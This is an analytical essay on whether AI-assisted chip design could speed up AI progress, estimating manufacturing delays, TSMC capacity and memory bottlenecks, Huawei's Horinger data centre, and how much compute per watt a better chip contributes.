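There seems to be no survey specifically about AI and chip design. The closest evidence is a large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, respondents gave a 40 to 60 percent chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. They gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly more capable than people within two years of matching them. The answers are compatible if many respondents expect AI to speed up its own improvement but to take longer than two years to get that far. 80,000 Hours considers the 10 percent too low.

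The survey is almost three years old, and AI researchers have since tended to underestimate the pace of progress. AI experts also do not necessarily know much about chip factories or economics. 80,000 Hours says that most economists remain sceptical of explosive growth and that financial markets do not seem to expect it. It replies that economists usually model AI as a tool that helps workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in models where AI and robots can replace workers. But those models assume that AI can replace workers so completely, which many of the sceptics doubt.

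People who expect rapid change disagree about what will drive it. 80,000 Hours describes one group, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, that expects better algorithms to produce an intelligence explosion within three to 12 months of its start. Another group, mostly economists, expects little from AI improving its own software and thinks that chips and robots will drive a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. Automated chip design matters much more in the second group's forecast, but so do the other limits on chip supply.

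## What lies between a finished chip design and a more capable model

The growth models represent everything between a new chip design and extra computing power as a simple delay. Schedules from real projects show what happens during that delay, and sales records show how much computing power results. These schedules and records are the best available test of steps 4 and 5, in which better or faster design gives AI developers more compute and that compute leads to a better model.

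### From tape-out to an installed chip

At tape-out, the chip exists only as a file. Manufacturing starts with the masks, and a set costs over $30 million at 2 nanometres. That hardly matters for a chip that sells in volume. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei's chip plans, so a set of masks costs about as much as 750 of these chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026.

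It is hard to shorten the schedule by spending more. The wafers spend three to four months in the factory, and the logic dies they yield are only part of an AI chip. A logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make, sit next to it, and a thin layer of silicon underneath connects the two with thousands of fine wires. TSMC calls its method of assembling these parts CoWoS. A shortage of any part delays the rest, so finished logic dies may have to wait for memory or for a place on the packaging line. Engineers then test the packaged chip, get software running on it and decide whether the design needs a revision.

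Shan and colleagues give enough dates to follow OpenAI's Jalapeño through most of these stages.

| Date | Stage | Months since tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | 6 |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results; a revised version is in the factory | 9 |
| During 2027 | Production gradually increases | 14 onwards |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned output | About 24 |

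The May date is an inference. OpenAI had its results within nine months of tape-out, after only three months of work on the physical chip. The revision is a chance to fix faults, and the revised version also does about 25 percent more work per watt.

Chips also need a building, power and cooling. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes four months between the sale of a chip and its first use. With the same lag, most Jalapeños would first be in use in spring 2028, about 28 months after engineers finished the original design.

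Nvidia is faster. Its Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, and Shan and colleagues report that the first systems were starting to ship to customers in August 2026, ten months later. But delivering the first systems is much easier than delivering most of the output, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Nvidia also has better access to TSMC's capacity. Chen (2026) cites industry sources in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* who say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging.

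### How much time faster design saves

Let D be the months of design, M the months from tape-out to useful volume, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the design. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle speeds up by

(D + M) / (D/s + M)

Suppose design takes 24 months and everything afterwards takes another 24, as it does for Jalapeño. If AI cuts design to six months, the cycle falls from 48 months to 30, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even instant design could only double the speed. These speed-ups depend on which milestone counts as the end of the cycle.

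| End of the cycle | Months after tape-out | Speed-up if design falls from 24 months to 6 | Speed-up with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments (Rubin) | 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Most of the output (Jalapeño) | 24 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Most of the output installed | 28 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

AI could also shorten the months after tape-out. First silicon rarely succeeds, and a full revision takes perhaps six months if it has to repeat the path Jalapeño's first version took to the laboratory. If better verification made one revision unnecessary, the 24 months would fall to 18, and the whole cycle would fall from 30 months to 24. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5 percent of the hardware, so engineers might learn earlier some of what they now learn from silicon. AI agents have already sped up the programming of the chip, but none of these changes shortens the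 months a wafer spends in the factory.

A more serious objection to the calculation is that chip companies start each generation before finishing the previous one. Nvidia is starting to ship Rubin and has already planned its successor, Feynman, for 2028. Companies with overlapping projects can release a chip every year even if each one takes four years. Faster design then has other benefits. A team that needs six months per design instead of 24 can complete four designs in the same time and manufacture the best, or build separate chips for different kinds of work.

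Faster design can also fit the chip to newer models. Google announced its TurboQuant compression method on 24 March 2026, and Krishna and colleagues published an accelerator for it designed by their agent on 7 May, 44 days later. Large companies have to guess much further ahead. OpenAI decided against separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers because the balance between the two jobs keeps changing, and it would have had to decide in advance how many of each chip to make. Shorter design times would make such specialisation less risky. But with 24 months between tape-out and volume production, even a chip that took no time to design would be two years behind the models it runs.

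Overlapping projects also don't shorten the feedback in step 5. A chip can help design its successor only once it is running, so each cycle still includes manufacturing, packaging and installation in a data centre. Companies can release chips more often than that, but the extra chips will have been designed without help from the ones immediately before them.

### Limits on the number of chips

More designs do not lead to more chips if the factories are full. Chen reports that Amazon's cloud division recently increased its AI tape-outs and obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity for its chip subsidiary. That capacity was already short, so Amazon's gain probably left less for other customers, at least until TSMC builds more.

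Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023. Packaging was the scarcest of the three from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. TSMC responded by expanding quickly. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection that its CoWoS capacity would grow from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* expected the packaging shortfall to fall from 20 to 10 percent over 2026, but found that chips were arriving no faster because memory had become the tighter limit.

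Memory also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the share for the logic die, which AI agents are learning to design, stayed at about 13 or 14 percent. If a better layout halved the cost of every logic die, component spending would fall by only about 7 percent, so any improvement in the die's performance is worth far more than the savings.

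Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Phones and other products used most of the remaining logic production. In principle, AI chips could therefore use about eight times as many logic wafers without any new factories. If AI demand for logic grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in a little over two years, and AI companies would have to outbid all other buyers to get there. By September 2026, Chen was reporting shortages at both 3 and 2 nanometres.

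TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply," as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. In October the company said that it had checked its customers' finances, building sites and power supplies, and that demand still exceeded supply. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC benefits when chips seem scarce, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 based on that forecast. Historically, its capacity grew by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year. A faster design tool would not get its new factories into production sooner. TSMC now has about 25 construction projects under way, and a 3-nanometre factory that it announced in October should start volume production in the first half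 of 2028, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*.

The total computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The fastest growth came with the first boom in Nvidia's H100, and the current rate may reflect a lull between chip generations. Most of the increase can come from making more chips rather than better ones. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in number and doubled in total computing power from the second to the third quarter of 2026. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of that increase came from making more chips and 28 percent from making more powerful ones. Demand seems to be growing even faster. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is far outpacing the capacity to produce them.

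These shortages make faster chip design less valuable and better chip design more valuable, because if the number of wafers is fixed, compute can grow only by getting more work out of each one. The same applies to memory. A chip that compresses a model's intermediate results, as Krishna and colleagues' accelerator does, gets more use out of each stack of HBM.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

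Huawei has plenty of electricity and long experience of chip design, but US export controls restrict its access to advanced manufacturing and memory. Its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much this limits its computing power. Cottier and Bye estimated the power capacity of the campus's buildings from satellite images of their cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They conclude that about 113,000 Ascend chips are running there, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

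Slower chips account for about half of the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. Most of Horinger's chips perform at about 0.76 times the level of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 reach about 2.5 times. With the same number of B300s, Horinger would have the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, a quarter of Colossus 2. The rest of the gap comes from having fewer chips. Manufacturing also explains part of the difference in speed, since TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as Huawei's Chinese supplier, SMIC, can.

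Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in total in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. If it can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Clever design has helped. Half of those 1.5 million chips are a version that appears to use slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei aims it at reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing answers. Its designers also reduced the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density d, the share of good dies of area A is

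Y = e^(−dA)

If we assume, for illustration, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones. Choosing the smaller dies would therefore yield about 70 percent more usable silicon per wafer, a large gain from a design decision. Huawei is still about 25 times behind Nvidia, which suggests that better design can only partly make up for limited manufacturing. Export controls make Huawei an extreme case, and Nvidia's lead also reflects better chip architecture. A company with full access to TSMC would get more from the same design skill.

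### Where electricity is the limit

In the United States, OpenAI and some other companies have the opposite problem, a shortage of power. Shan and colleagues report that new grid connections take longer than new chips or buildings, so Colossus 2 relies heavily on on-site generators. When power is the limit, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt lets a full data centre do 1.5 times as much work without a new power plant. This is the most direct route from better design to more compute, and the strongest evidence for step 4.

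OpenAI's growth shows how much this route has contributed so far. Its electrical capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that its compute rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute per watt therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 in two years. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for a fifth of the increase in compute, and the added electrical capacity accounts for the rest. Because the 0.2 figure is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than a quarter.

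Saving power can also make shortages of memory and packaging capacity worse. The rated power of one GB200 is enough for 1.7 Jalapeños. Each Jalapeño has one large compute die and each GB200 has two, so the total amount of logic is similar. But each Jalapeño needs its own memory and has to be packaged separately.

### What one better chip buys

If a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, then a new chip that multiplies a developer's compute by g, with nothing else changed, supplies this share of it:

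log g / log 1,000

For a company with a fixed power supply and enough new chips to replace all its existing ones, the 1.5- to 1.9-fold gain per watt that OpenAI measured for Jalapeño would be 6 to 9 percent of the jump.

| Gain per watt | Share of a thousandfold jump | Equal gains needed for the whole jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (Jalapeño's revision) | 3% | 31 |
| 1.5 (Jalapeño, lowest result) | 6% | 17 |
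| 1.9 (Jalapeño, highest result) | 9% | 11 |
| 5.4 (Nvidia's claim for Rubin over Blackwell) | 24% | 4 |

Even with a new chip generation every year, gains like Jalapeño's would take 11 to 17 years to compound into one thousandfold jump. Rubin's gain looks much larger, but Nvidia's figure is for whole systems and includes gains from newer memory and software. The thousandfold estimate is rough, and the next jump may need more or less.

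Better algorithms add to the gains from better chips. If developers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the chips they buy, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and increases a thousandfold in about two and a half years. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about a third of that growth, and better chip design accounts for only part of that third. In the 18 months that AI might save on a design, algorithms improving at that rate would contribute about 39 percent of a thousandfold increase on the same scale, several times as much as the chip itself.

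These figures probably understate the benefit of better hardware for running models, as opposed to training them. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An agent's speed also depends on memory and the links between chips, and a count of operations misses improvements in those. If step 5 works mainly by letting companies run more AI researchers, the capacity to run agents is the more relevant measure.
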